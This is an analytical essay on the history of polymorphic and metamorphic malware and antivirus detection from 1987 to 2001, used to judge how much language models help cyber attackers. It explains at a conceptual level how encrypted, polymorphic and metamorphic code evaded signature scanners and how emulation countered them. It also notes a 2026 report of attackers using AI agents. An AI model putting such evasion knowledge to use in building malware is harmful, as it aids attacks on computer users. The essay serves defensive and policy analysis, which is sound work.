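# What the polymorphic malware arms race predicts about AI uplift to cyber offence

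## How antivirus software recognises malware and why attackers change their code

Polymorphic malware is malicious software whose code differs in each copy while its effect stays the same. Virus writers began producing it around 1990. Antivirus programs of the time searched files for a fixed piece of a virus's code, so they missed viruses that had none. Antivirus companies developed new detection methods, and malware authors still counter such methods with new kinds of variation. Nachenberg (1997), an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, wrote in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* that his own industry was partly responsible for the growing complexity of viruses. He had seen virus authors invent more devious programs each time antivirus products improved.

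Language models, AI systems that generate text and code on request, now make it very easy to rewrite a program in many forms. Governments and AI companies try to measure how much these models help attackers, which they call "uplift". The history of polymorphic malware is relevant to that measurement because it documents what happened when program variants became easy to produce in the past.

### Signatures

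A signature is a pattern of content that a scanner uses to recognise known malware. According to Nachenberg, researchers in the early years took each new virus apart and looked for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every infected file and in no other program. They added that sequence to a list, and the scanner searched every program on the computer for every sequence on the list.

The narrowest kind of signature is a cryptographic hash, a number calculated from the whole content of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one character of a file changes its hash. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the body that sets the internet's technical standards, puts the false alarms from a suitable hash at "effectively nil". It also calls hashes fragile because any trivial edit to the file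 alters them.

A sequence of bytes from inside the file can identify more than one version of a virus. *Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008), a survey of detection methods, reports that sixteen distinctive bytes were usually enough to identify older 16-bit programs without false alarms, while the 32-bit programs that followed could need longer sequences. Analysts who have several versions of a virus can compare them and choose a sequence that all the versions share. One entry in the list then detects the whole group, and sometimes versions nobody has seen yet.

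A sample is one file, a variant is a changed version of a program, and a family is all the variants of common origin. A fingerprint identifies a sample, while a family signature identifies what the variants have in common. In January 2023, Paine and colleagues counted about 5.5 million fingerprints, or file hashes, but only about 27,000 malware families in AlienVault, an open community for sharing threat information. This is roughly 200 fingerprints per family. The ratio is rough because members submit what they happen to find, but it shows that a count of new files is a poor guide to the number of new programs.

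Recognising malware is like screening a company's post for a fraudulent letter that asks the accounts department to pay a supplier's invoices into a new bank account. Staff in the post room could keep a copy of the letter and reject anything identical to it. This would never stop an honest letter, but the fraudster could get past it by moving a comma. Staff could instead look for a telling phrase, such as "owing to an audit of our usual bank". That would catch every version containing the phrase, along with the occasional letter from an honest supplier whose bank was under audit. Or they could ignore the wording and hold back every letter that asks for payment to an unfamiliar account. Rewriting the letter would no longer help the fraudster, but staff would have to telephone every honest supplier that had changed banks.

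### What stays constant when malware changes

Malware authors have used three main methods to change their code. The useful distinction between them is what stays the same from copy to copy, because defenders can look for it.

Encrypted malware scrambles its main body with a different key in each copy, but every copy carries the same short routine to unscramble it. Nachenberg found that most of these routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was enough for a signature, though a signature that short was more likely to match a harmless program.

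Polymorphic malware encrypts the same body differently in each copy and also varies the routine that decrypts it. A component called a mutation engine produces this variation, and other malware writers can reuse it instead of writing their own. The file may therefore show no fixed sequence, but the malware still has to decrypt the body to run it, and the decrypted body is the same in every copy. Defenders learned to run the suspect program inside a simulated computer, a technique called emulation, and wait for it to decrypt the body.

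Metamorphic malware rewrites its own body. Ször and Ferrie explain in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that it has neither a decrypting routine nor a constant body, so even a scanner that inspects the computer's memory finds no fixed code to match. The malware's behaviour stays constant, but a defender needs more elaborate analysis to recognise that behaviour or some regularity in the rewriting.

The fraudster can change his letter in the same three ways. He could write it in cipher, with a plain note on top explaining how to decode it, but the post room would learn to recognise the note. He could reword the note for every letter, and the post room would have to decode each letter before reading it. Or he could drop the cipher and reword the whole letter each time, leaving the post room only the request for money to recognise.

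Nachenberg points out that a virus that changed its own code at random would usually crash the program it had infected and so reveal itself. Mutation engines therefore generate alternative code that performs the same function, rather than making random changes as biological mutation does. This made the engines hard to write, and most were far more complex than the viruses that used them. A variant from any source, including a language model, must also both look different and still work.

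### Static and behavioural detection

All the signatures described so far are used in static detection, which examines a file's contents without running it. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, either on the user's machine or in a test environment. For example, it might flag a program for overwriting a user's documents one after another, whatever its code looks like.

Static detection is fast, and a narrow signature rarely raises a false alarm, but the method is weak against malware that the defender has not seen before. Heuristics, which are general rules about what a suspicious file looks like, are meant to cover this gap, but they raise more false alarms. Konstantinou considers false alarms a serious commercial problem, because users stop trusting a scanner that flags harmless programs and then stop buying it. Nachenberg adds that somebody has to spend time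 and money finding out whether each reported infection is real.

Behavioural detection is harder for the defender. A program has to run before anyone can observe its behaviour, which takes time. Nachenberg estimated that simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus of his day, but would be too slow for any ordinary user to accept. Behaviour is also ambiguous. Paine and colleagues give the example of a remote administration tool, software that lets one person control another person's computer. Its use is probably legitimate when support staff run it during working hours, but may be an intrusion when somebody else runs it on the same network at night. They conclude that behavioural detection produces more false alarms and needs better-trained analysts, but lasts longer because attackers find it very painful to change how they work.

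The word "painful" comes from a well-known ranking, the Pyramid of Pain. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from the security company Sqrrl, explains how its security architect David Bianco uses the pyramid to sort clues by how hard they are for defenders to collect and use, and by how much trouble this causes an attacker. File hashes are at the bottom. Above them come internet addresses, domain names, the traces that an attack leaves on networks and machines, the attacker's tools, and at the top the attacker's whole way of operating. An attacker can change a hash in a moment, but changing a way of operating may mean planning a different attack. The order is a rule of thumb, and Paine and colleagues say that the exact trade-off between pain, fragility and precision still needs research.

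Defenders can combine clues from more than one level. Two clues that are each too vague to justify an alarm can justify one when they occur together, which is one reason a new file hash may conceal less than it seems to.

### The attack chain

An attacker whose file evades every scanner has not yet stolen or damaged anything. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, and defenders have used versions of this model ever since. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file (weaponisation), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses a weakness to run it (exploitation), establishes a lasting presence (installation), opens a channel for sending instructions (command and control), and finally carries out the intended theft or damage (actions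 on objectives). The paper calls this sequence a "chain" because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process".

The campaigns of APT33, a group that industry analysts believe is state-sponsored, followed such a chain. According to Paine and colleagues, the group emailed selected people documents that imitated real publications. Opening a document gave the attackers a first foothold. From there they tried to move to other machines and obtain administrators' passwords, and in some cases they wiped the hard drives of as many computers as they could reach. Investigators gave defenders nine file hashes and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven domain names to search for. If the attackers had changed every malicious file, the hashes would have been useless, but the addresses and domain names would still have worked, as would any alarm set off by an unfamiliar machine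 using an administrator's password.

Let *p* be the chance that the attacker's files escape recognition and *q* the chance that everything else in the attack succeeds. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds with probability *p* × *q*, so better evasion can multiply the success rate by at most 1/*p*. As an invented example, if files already escape half the time and the rest of the attack works once in fifty attempts, perfect evasion raises the success rate from one in a hundred to one in fifty. If files escape only once in a hundred attempts, perfect evasion raises the success rate a hundredfold. How much a new variant helps therefore depends on whether recognition is the bottleneck, the stage whose cost or difficulty limits the whole attack. Independence is a simplification, since an intruder who stays unrecognised also has more time for the later stages.

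The chain is also a simplification. The security blog Telecom Tidbits does not treat the stages as a strict sequence, and it notes that critics doubt whether the chain fits present-day attacks. Some attacks skip parts of the chain. APT33, for example, sometimes tricked people into giving up their passwords and then used a freely available tool to get into their email accounts. Other attacks do not involve devices that run antivirus software. Paine and colleagues mention Owari, a network of hijacked household and office devices on which nobody could have installed such software, so its operators had no need to disguise their code from it.

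### Novelty, operational advantage and uplift

Novelty is how much a malware sample differs from earlier ones, whatever its effect. It is easy to measure, for instance by comparing files or counting the scanners that fail to recognise the sample. Operational advantage means completing more attacks, or attacking faster, at larger scale or at lower cost, against defenders who respond. It is much harder to measure because it depends on the rest of the attack chain and on what the defenders do next.

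Novelty and operational advantage can each occur without the other. A program so heavily rewritten that it no longer runs is very novel but useless. Attackers gained an advantage with hardly any novelty in the autumn of 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the agents' tools offered no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The attackers still benefited considerably because the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failures and cost little to run in large numbers. The agents were also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might not be. This fits the forecast in the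 NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably leave attackers' goals much as they are while increasing their speed, scale and efficiency.

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with an AI model beyond what the same attacker achieves with existing tools and services. The NCSC also used the term, but it compared the AI agents with human attackers who did not have them. For malware variants, the proper baseline is an attacker who can already use a mutation engine or pay someone to disguise a file. A model that produces a thousand working variants provides little uplift to an attacker who could already get them, though it may provide a lot to one who could not.

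If a model makes variants almost free, the attacker can make more attempts on the same budget and lose less time when a variant is detected. If preparing a fresh variant accounts for 5 per cent of the cost of an attempted attack, free variants let the same budget pay for about 5 per cent more attempts. If it accounts for 80 per cent, the budget pays for five times as many. The time lost depends on how quickly the attacker can replace a detected variant. Detection lag is the time from a variant's first use until defenders reliably detect it, and rebuild time is the time an attacker needs to replace a detected variant with an undetected one. An attacker with a long rebuild time loses working days whenever a signature comes out. An attacker who automates the replacement, creating a rebuild loop, can shorten the interruption to almost nothing, provided that the defenders are recognising something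 the new variant has changed.

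## 1987 to 1992: encrypted viruses, polymorphic viruses and the Mutation Engine

Scanners in the late 1980s detected a virus by searching for a short sequence of bytes that every copy of it contained. Virus Bulletin (1991), a British trade journal that printed these patterns for its readers, considered 8 to 10 bytes enough in July 1989 but had since increased the length to 24. Longer patterns cause fewer false alarms but don't eliminate them. In November 1991 the journal published a pattern for a rare virus that also matched COMMAND.COM, a file on almost every computer running MS-DOS, then the main operating system for personal computers. Longer patterns are also less likely to match new variants of a virus. Between 1987 and 1992, virus authors first made the shared bytes harder to find and then removed them.

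### From a fixed decryptor to a variable one

Cascade, which appeared in 1987, was one of the first viruses to encrypt its body. According to Ször and Ferrie, it began with a constant decryptor, the routine that decrypts the rest of the virus, so analysts could take their detection pattern from that routine. This made identification less precise, because the decryptor does not show which version of the virus it decrypts.

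An author could defeat such a pattern by changing the decryptor by hand. In December 1991 Virus Bulletin listed a version of Cascade, reportedly from Sweden, whose author had altered the encryption routine, probably to get past a particular scanner. The entry included a new pattern for it. But a virus did not need disguise to spread. Cascade was the third most reported virus in the journal's figures for January to October 1991, with 19 of 265 reports, although analysts had known it for years. Presumably many computers had no up-to-date scanner.

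Oligomorphic viruses choose among a limited set of decryptors. Ször and Ferrie's example is Memorial, a later Windows 95 virus that could build 96 of them. A defender could list a pattern for each decryptor, but would first have to find all 96. If each decryptor was equally likely, an analyst collecting copies of the virus would need about 500 on average to see them all. Most antivirus companies instead decrypted the body and looked for a pattern there. Ször and Ferrie found that some products they tested still missed some copies of Memorial, and attributed this to analysts not having studied the virus closely enough.

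The 1260 virus of 1990 varied the decryptor itself, so a short list could not cover all its decryptors. The security company CrowdStrike calls it the first polymorphic virus and traces it to research meant to show the limits of scanners. Virus Bulletin reported in December 1992 that one specialist had called such self-modifying encryption "impossible" when 1260 appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) instead names Flip, a virus of July 1990, as the first.

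### Tequila and Maltese Amoeba

Polymorphic viruses became a practical problem in 1991. Broadcom's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, originally a 1996 Symantec paper, attributes the first widespread polymorphic infections to Tequila and Maltese Amoeba.

Tequila came from the same Swiss authors as Flip, according to The Christian Science Monitor. It was the fourth most reported virus in Virus Bulletin's figures for January to October 1991, with 18 reports, one fewer than Cascade. New Zealand 2 had the most, with 68. The journal warned that its records were incomplete, so the order matters more than the exact numbers.

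Maltese Amoeba does not appear in those figures because nobody knew it existed. On 1 November 1991 an organisation in Liverpool telephoned the journal about a computer that had displayed four lines of William Blake and frozen. Other victims, including one in Damascus, soon reported the same thing. The virus had overwritten the start of their hard disks. Jim Bates, a virus researcher, already had a sample from Malta and had sent it the day before to the antivirus company Sophos, where it was queued for analysis. Bates had disassembled the whole virus by half past nine the next morning, and by that evening the British company S&S had updated its scanner to detect it. A date in the virus's message suggested that its authors had released it on 16 March. If so, it had been spreading for more than seven months. None of the journal's scanners had detected it.

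Polymorphism explains little of this detection lag. A virus with constant code would also have escaped detection until somebody sent in a sample, unless it happened to share a pattern with a known relative. The journal concluded that virus-specific detection is useless against unknown threats. Polymorphism did make the analysis harder. James Beckett, who examined the virus for the journal, found that no simple pattern would work and that the analyst had to establish every way the decryptor could change. Defenders still had a working detector less than two days after the first telephone call, so almost all of the delay came from not having noticed the virus.

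### What the Mutation Engine changed

Until 1992, anyone writing a polymorphic virus also had to write the code that varied its decryptor, which was usually harder than writing the virus itself. Early that year, a Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger released such code as a separate component, the Mutation Engine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that he uploaded it to several bulletin boards, which people dialled into to exchange messages and files. He included instructions and a telephone number for technical support, but callers got no response. *1992 Michelangelo*, a history supplied by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, adds that the package contained a simple virus as an example.

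Virus authors attached the engine to their own viruses, and it encrypted each new copy and produced a new decryptor for it. Virus Bulletin (1992) explained that an author still had to know assembly language, the low-level language in which most viruses were then written, but did not need to understand the engine. Someone who could write only a simple virus could therefore disguise it as well as Dark Avenger could.

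The Virus Construction Set of 1990 let people who could not program make viruses, but according to Virus Bulletin every one was 1,077 bytes long and a single pattern detected them all. The later Mutation Engine disguised viruses, but its users still had to write the virus themselves.

### The forecasts of 1992

John McAfee, whose company sold one of the most popular scanners, was among the first to raise the alarm. On 5 April he told New York Newsday, in an article reprinted in Chaos Digest (1993), that the engine was "the next major nightmare". He said it could attach to any virus and make it virtually undetectable to antivirus software. Steve Gibson, a columnist for the trade weekly InfoWorld, wrote that spring that "the game is forever changed". In a later column, reprinted in the virus writers' magazine 40Hex (1992), Gibson said he had learned from McAfee that Dark Avenger's bulletin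 board had published the engine's source code, which would have allowed other programmers to alter it. Gibson was probably mistaken, since in September Virus Bulletin was still expecting the source code to appear.

On 11 May McAfee's company issued a much calmer statement, which appears in *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!* (Bishop, 1992). The company assured users of its scanner that they had nothing to fear, because the scanner had been able to detect the engine since March. Igor Grebert, one of the company's programmers, explained that no three bytes stayed constant from one copy to the next, which made conventional pattern matching impossible. The scanner used statistical analysis instead. But a vice-president warned that anybody with a modem could now be "in the virus business overnight" and that the problem would grow exponentially for unprotected systems.

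Those who raised the alarm and those who offered reassurance agreed that matching a fixed pattern would not work against the engine, but disagreed about whether scanners had a better method. Both messages also helped to sell scanners. Newsday's reporter made a similar point about Michelangelo, a virus due to erase hard disks on 6 March. McAfee had made headlines by saying that the virus might have infected as many as five million computers, though he complained that the press had misquoted him. *1992 Michelangelo* puts the number of machines that failed at between 5,000 and 10,000.

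Alan Solomon, a British competitor of McAfee's, did not consider the engine a threat, but he told The Christian Science Monitor in May that polymorphic viruses in general were "a major pain". In June he predicted that nobody would ever develop a virus that a scanner could not detect. Virus Bulletin replied that this was true but not reassuring, because a scanner that flagged every file would detect any virus. It attributed Solomon's confidence to the fact that he always saw the code after its author had written it, and it reported his claim to have cracked the engine within 24 hours.

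Virus Bulletin was more worried about how much effort detection would take. In September it predicted that other engines would follow, that polymorphism would become standard practice among virus writers, and that antivirus companies would have far more work. A decade later, Ször and Ferrie wrote that some scanners had not survived the polymorphic viruses of the MS-DOS period.

### Bontchev's tests

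Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, checked the antivirus companies' claims. His colleague Morton Swimmer let Fear, a virus that used the engine, infect files normally until they filled a 40-megabyte disk. This produced 9,471 infected files, all but four of them different. Bontchev posted the first results in May 1992, and Chaos Digest reprinted them. He posted more on 5 June in VIRUS-L Digest (1992), a mailing list about computer viruses.

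| Scanner | Results posted | Infected files missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 (Solomon) | 21 May | 744 | 7.86% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 21 May | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89-B (McAfee) | 21 May | 4 | 0.04% |
| AntiVir IV, trial version | 27 May | 584 | 6.17% |
| Virex 2.3 | 5 June | 664 | 7.0% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 5 June | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 5 June | 0 | 0% |
| Digital Dispatch's detector | 5 June | 0 | 0% |

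Ször and Ferrie recall that the worst products in Bontchev's tests missed as many as 10 per cent. Solomon may well have understood the engine within a day, but months later his scanner still missed one infected file in thirteen. McAfee's claim of 11 May was much closer to the truth, but not quite accurate. An advertising bulletin soon presented the four misses as "99.95% effectiveness". McAfee's company denied writing it. Bontchev protested that all three scanners in his first test had failed, insisting that a scanner that misses any instance of a virus does not detect that virus.

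His strictness makes sense because viruses copy themselves. Suppose a scanner misses a share *m* of the copies, and the user replaces every detected file with a clean backup. The missed files stay infected and reinfect the clean ones. Each new copy takes a new form, so the scanner again misses a share *m* of them. After *n* rounds, the share of programs with an infection the scanner cannot detect is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. If *m* is 10 per cent, that is 65 per cent after ten rounds and 90 per cent after 22. Ször and Ferrie had this process in mind when they warned that an initial miss of 10 per cent could build up to 100 per cent on a single machine.

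At McAfee's rate of 0.04 per cent, the same process would need about 1,600 rounds to reach even half the programs. At such low rates, one missed file can still start the infection again. On a machine with 200 infected programs, the chance of missing at least one would be about 8 per cent for McAfee's scanner and 24 per cent for F-Prot. The May version of Solomon's scanner would almost certainly miss at least one.

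Some of Bontchev's colleagues disagreed with him. Virus Bulletin described a camp that thought it adequate to detect 99 per cent of infected files, or even fewer, because a few detected files are enough to show that a machine is infected. In their view, the user should then delete every program on the machine and restore them all from clean originals. This works if users do it, since they delete the missed files with the rest. It does not help somebody who checks a single program on a borrowed disk, where there is no second infected file to reveal the virus.

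Bontchev also pointed out that a virus author could run the same test and release a virus that produced only the forms a particular scanner missed. The scanner's miss rate on random copies would then not predict how well it detected that virus.

The scanners improved quickly. Solomon's had 744 misses, and an update less than three weeks newer had one. By September Fridrik Skulason, who wrote F-Prot and was technical editor of Virus Bulletin, had generated slightly more than a million files with the engine overnight, and his scanner had detected every one. Virus Bulletin asked whether a million was enough for a virus with billions of possible forms. If the files were a random sample, zero misses in a million puts the true miss rate below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence, however many forms are possible. Such a test cannot show that the rate is zero. A newer McAfee scanner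 reportedly missed some of the engine's files. In a November discussion of that report, Stolz (1992) quotes Bontchev as agreeing that testing could not establish that a scanner would catch every mutation.

The engine's output probably varied less than people supposed. Participants in a debate reprinted in Chaos Digest put the number of possible forms at anything from 4.3 billion to 2^512, a 155-digit number. One of them, Charlie Moore, rightly found it odd that fewer than 10,000 test files included duplicates. The files make about 45 million pairs, so four duplicates is about what one would expect if the engine had some 11 million equally likely forms. Or it may have produced a few forms often and most of them hardly ever.

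Some forms may not have worked. Ross Greenberg, who wrote one of the scanners, reported in VIRUS-L Digest that in some of his 10,000 test files the infected program no longer ran, which would soon have alerted a user. Bontchev maintained that the engine did not destroy files.

### How many viruses used the engine

Few virus writers used Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine. *1992 Michelangelo* counts "about a dozen or two" viruses that used it. *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, an unsigned compilation, gives 33 and calls the engine the most widespread polymorphic generator. Neither source is reliable enough to establish the exact number, but the two counts are similar in scale. Virus Bulletin put the number of known viruses at around 3,000 in December 1992, so even the higher count is about 1 per cent of the total. *From Michelangelo to Self-Mutating Engine* (Botezatu, 2008) notes that experts had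 expected far more.

*1992 Michelangelo* explains that virus authors soon realised that a scanner that could detect one virus using the Mutation Engine could easily detect them all. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, had written detection for the engine itself rather than for any particular virus that used it. When Cryptlab, a new virus that used the engine, appeared that summer, Virus Bulletin told its readers that existing detectors should catch it without any problems. Using the engine saved virus authors the hardest part of the work, but it also gave their viruses a feature that defenders had already studied.

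This explanation comes from a company that sold scanners, and there are other possible ones. People who could not program could not use the engine, and those who could program may have preferred to write their own. But easier tools did not lead to large numbers of new viruses either. Two kits released in the summer of 1992 let people with little or no programming knowledge create viruses, and Virus Bulletin wrote that researchers feared a disk with a thousand new ones would arrive in the post after a single weekend. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, people made only dozens of viruses with these kits in the following year.

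A count of viruses does not show how many computers they infected. None of the 35 incidents reported to Virus Bulletin in Britain in July 1992 involved a virus that used the engine. With so few incidents, the true share could have been as high as 8 per cent, and victims cannot report a virus they have not noticed, as Maltese Amoeba had shown. But other polymorphic viruses were spreading. Nine of the 35 incidents involved Spanish Telecom, Tequila or Flip, all of which The Christian Science Monitor classed as polymorphic.

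The engine had more success as a model for other programmers. *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review* notes that almost every later polymorphic generator came with documentation that imitated Dark Avenger's. He had told an interviewer in May 1992 that his engine was far from perfect but "good enough to show the idea", The Christian Science Monitor reported.

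## 1992 to 2001: emulators, metamorphic viruses and the limits of detection

Antivirus companies responded to the Mutation Engine by writing detection code specifically for it. Nachenberg describes the drawbacks of doing this for every engine. A trained researcher had to study the engine thoroughly and write a program to recognise its decryptors, which could take months. The extra code slowed the scanner. It also sometimes flagged legitimate programs as viruses, because a complex engine's decryptors took so many forms. By the mid-1990s, several companies had a more general method that did not require recognising the decryptor.

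### How emulation answered polymorphism

Emulation works because a polymorphic virus always decrypts itself to the same body. The scanner runs the suspect program from its first instruction inside an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor and its memory. In an infected program, the virus's decryptor usually runs early and writes the decrypted body into the simulated memory. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the memory that the program has changed for ordinary signatures. The virus cannot harm the real computer during this process.

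Nachenberg pointed out that the virus decrypts itself for the scanner, so the complexity of the encryption hardly matters. The scanner can also examine the whole virus body, so it can identify the exact strain and raises far fewer false alarms. In *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, Beaucamps (2007) credits the Russian researcher Eugene Kaspersky with working out the technique in 1992.

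The hardest part was deciding when to stop. A scanner can stop as soon as a signature matches, but a clean program never produces a match. Nearly all programs are clean, so the scanner needs a rule for when to stop without one. Nachenberg considered five minutes per program, which would have been far too long. At that rate, the 5,500 clean programs on which Virus Bulletin timed scanners in 1998 would have taken 19 days. A scanner could instead stop after 15 instructions unless the program had begun to behave like a decryptor. This was fast, but it missed viruses whose decryptors started with instructions that did nothing. Every product had its own rule, and researchers had not agreed on which was best.

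Each emulator also imitated one particular model of processor, so a virus written for a different model might not decrypt itself properly. Testing every file on emulators of all the roughly 20 models then in use would have made the scanner unusably slow. Companies could still write detection code by hand for such viruses, but only if there were few of them.

Emulation made polymorphism a poor use of virus authors' time. Nachenberg reported that they often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, and that a researcher could then add detection for it in minutes or hours. Ször and Ferrie gave similar figures, with an upper limit of a few days for detection, and attributed this speed partly to the small number of good engines available for reuse. All three worked for Symantec, which sold a scanner. These detection times leave out how long a sample took to reach the company and how long users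 took to install the update. Beaucamps warned in 2007 that a delay of a few hours or a day was enough for a well-made virus to spread very widely.

Independent testing supports the claim that most scanners could cope with polymorphic viruses. In November 1998 Virus Bulletin tested 20 products on more than 14,000 files infected with them. Fourteen products scored at least 95 per cent. None scored 100 per cent when scanning on demand, and the worst scored 31 per cent.

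In the summer of 1998, Marburg, a polymorphic virus for Windows 95, reached the public before most scanners could detect it reliably. It was on the cover discs of two computer magazines and the master disc of a popular game, WarGames. Péter Ször explained in Virus Bulletin that most companies had to change the scanning engine itself to detect Marburg reliably, which took longer than adding an entry to a list. Marburg also changed its decryptor only occasionally, so an analyst with samples from one computer would have seen few of its forms. That autumn, only a few products could detect it in all circumstances. Even so, Marburg accounted for only two of the 219 incidents that Virus Bulletin recorded in September 1998.

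### How metamorphic viruses removed the constant body

Emulation alone was not enough against metamorphic viruses, which have no constant body for it to reveal. But some early attempts at metamorphism changed less than they seemed to. Ször and Ferrie describe Ghost, a virus of May 2000 that shuffled its ten subroutines into a new order in each generation, giving it 10!, or 3,628,800, possible forms. The code inside each subroutine stayed the same, so a scanner could still find the virus with ordinary search patterns. The number of possible forms is therefore a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect.

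Evol, which appeared two months later, was harder to detect because it rewrote its instructions and disguised the fixed numbers it used. Search patterns based on those numbers failed after the third generation. Zperm, from the same year, never produced a constant body in the file or in memory.

Ször and Ferrie describe several ways to detect such viruses. One is to examine the structure of the file. Zmist, a virus from 2001, often made one section of an infected program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. Compressed programs have the same feature, so this check caused false alarms. Many viruses also mark the files they infect to avoid infecting them twice. Checking for the mark as well made false alarms less likely but could not rule them out.

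A scanner could also separate the code into instructions and ignore the junk. The virus Puron put different junk between its working instructions each time but always carried out those instructions in the same order, so the scanner could look for that order. ACG, an older and more complex virus, required an emulator. The scanner ran the program in the emulator and checked the values the program held whenever it made a request to the operating system. Some of these values were the same in every copy of a given version, because a virus can rewrite its own code freely but must still make requests in a form the operating system accepts.

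These methods worked, but they took a lot of engineering and scanning time. Ször and Ferrie noted that most products still sometimes missed ACG, even though testers used it regularly. If a scanner's engine could not run the necessary analysis, its maker had to release a new version of the whole product, which could take weeks or months. They also estimated that adding detection for a single virus that existed only in laboratories could slow scanning by 5 to 15 per cent. If ten such slowdowns compounded, a scan would take 1.6 to 4 times as long. The methods were therefore practical only while there were few metamorphic viruses.

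### Why metamorphic viruses stayed rare

A metamorphic virus has to analyse and rewrite its own code without breaking it, and carry the code that does this. Zmist was one of the most advanced examples. It took a program apart, inserted itself among the instructions and put the program back together. According to Ször and Ferrie, this required 32 megabytes of memory, and Zmist did not attempt it on computers with less than 16 megabytes. They put its body at roughly 20 kilobytes, while Nachenberg had found that almost all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes.

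The disguise also made Zmist less effective. The virus hid at a random place in the program, and sometimes the program never reached that place, so the virus never ran. Zmist was still unusually reliable. Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their tests, and they wrote that nobody, including the virus's author, had expected it to work.

Beaucamps wrote in 2007 that few viruses used advanced metamorphic techniques, and that the ones that did were "often buggy and easily detected and stopped". Beaucamps considered only Zmist and MetaPHOR, a virus from 2002, highly advanced.

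Virus authors also had easier ways to infect many computers, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. More than half of the incidents that Virus Bulletin recorded in September 1998 involved macro viruses, written in the simple programming languages built into programs such as Word and Excel. Ször and Ferrie observed that people were copying and pasting published code to make new email worms, which are programs that send themselves from computer to computer. They also noted that the move from MS-DOS to Windows had set virus authors back by years, since they had to learn new ways of infecting files before they could work on disguising their viruses. The sources do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

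Ször and Ferrie predicted that metamorphic worms would cause major problems on company networks. They were also worried about Bistro, a virus of October 2000 that sometimes rewrote part of the program it infected. If that program was a known worm, scanners might no longer recognise it. They feared that a more thorough version of this technique could endlessly turn old malware into new variants with no human involvement. Six years later, Beaucamps still considered advanced metamorphic viruses uncommon.

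### Virus construction kits

While a few experts worked on metamorphic viruses, other programmers built kits that made simple viruses easier to produce. *Virus Construction Kits* (Fuhs, 1994) listed six kits for people with little or no programming skill. In the first year, people made only dozens of viruses with the 1992 kits, but Beaucamps writes that these kits marked the start of virus creation "in thousands".

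The flood of kit-made viruses that researchers had feared in 1992 came in the autumn of 1998, when somebody sent a collection of 14,843 files to several antivirus companies and testers. Peter Morley of the antivirus company Network Associates described it in Virus Bulletin. His company received the collection on 2 October, found that almost all the files were new to it, and finished processing them in a week. According to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), the average analyst in April 1999 processed ten or more viruses a day by hand. At ten a day, one analyst would have needed about six working years to get through the collection.

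It could do this because most of the files came from two kits, PS-MPC and IVP, which six detection routines in the company's scanner already covered. Morley first ran the existing scanner, which recognised 94 per cent of the files. It failed to identify 891, although it flagged some or all of them as suspicious on general grounds. Four of the 891 were the generators that had produced the collection, and one was a file damaged by several infections. The other 886 were all variants of a single unfamiliar type, and Morley wrote one new routine that detected them all. Much of the remaining work went into extending the six older routines so that the scanner could also repair infected files.

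The number of files did cause one problem. The scanner identified each virus by a checksum, a short number calculated from the constant parts of its code. There were only about 65,000 possible checksums, so two different viruses sometimes had the same one, and the scanner might then apply the wrong repair and damage a file. Such a coincidence normally occurred about once every two years. Adding 3,000 viruses to a routine that already held 100 checksums created 300,000 pairs, so Morley expected four or five coincidences. He found slightly fewer and corrected them all by hand. A longer, 32-bit checksum would have reduced the expected number to less than 0.0001.

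The collection seems to have taken up some of analysts' time and done little other harm. Its maker had sent it to antivirus companies, and Morley did not report any infections among users. The journal's incident figures also show that few viruses caused trouble. Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 viruses for MS-DOS by November 1996, but the 219 incidents that Virus Bulletin recorded in September 1998 involved only 53 viruses of any kind. One of the 53 was Cascade, then eleven years old.

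The episode does not show that kits were harmless, because the maker sent the files to antivirus companies, which gave them everything they needed to write detection. Someone who had kept the generator private and released its viruses to the public might have infected many computers before a sample reached an analyst. The advantage would have come from a generator that defenders had not studied, and the other 14,000 files would have added very little.

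### What the theory rules out

Mathematical results from the same literature seem to imply that scanners cannot work. The earliest predates every virus described so far. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a procedure *D* existed, somebody could write a program that runs *D* on itself, then infects other files if *D* classifies it as not a virus and infects nothing otherwise. *D* would misclassify this program either way, so *D* cannot exist. Problems that no procedure can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable. Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent.

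The proof shows only that every scanner must fail on some programs. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a scanner can still be right nearly all the time, and that its maker can choose which mistakes it makes. Flagging more programs catches more viruses but raises more false alarms, and vendors of commercial scanners accept some mistakes of each kind. They make this choice when they limit how long an emulator runs each program, accepting that it will miss a few viruses so that the scan can finish.

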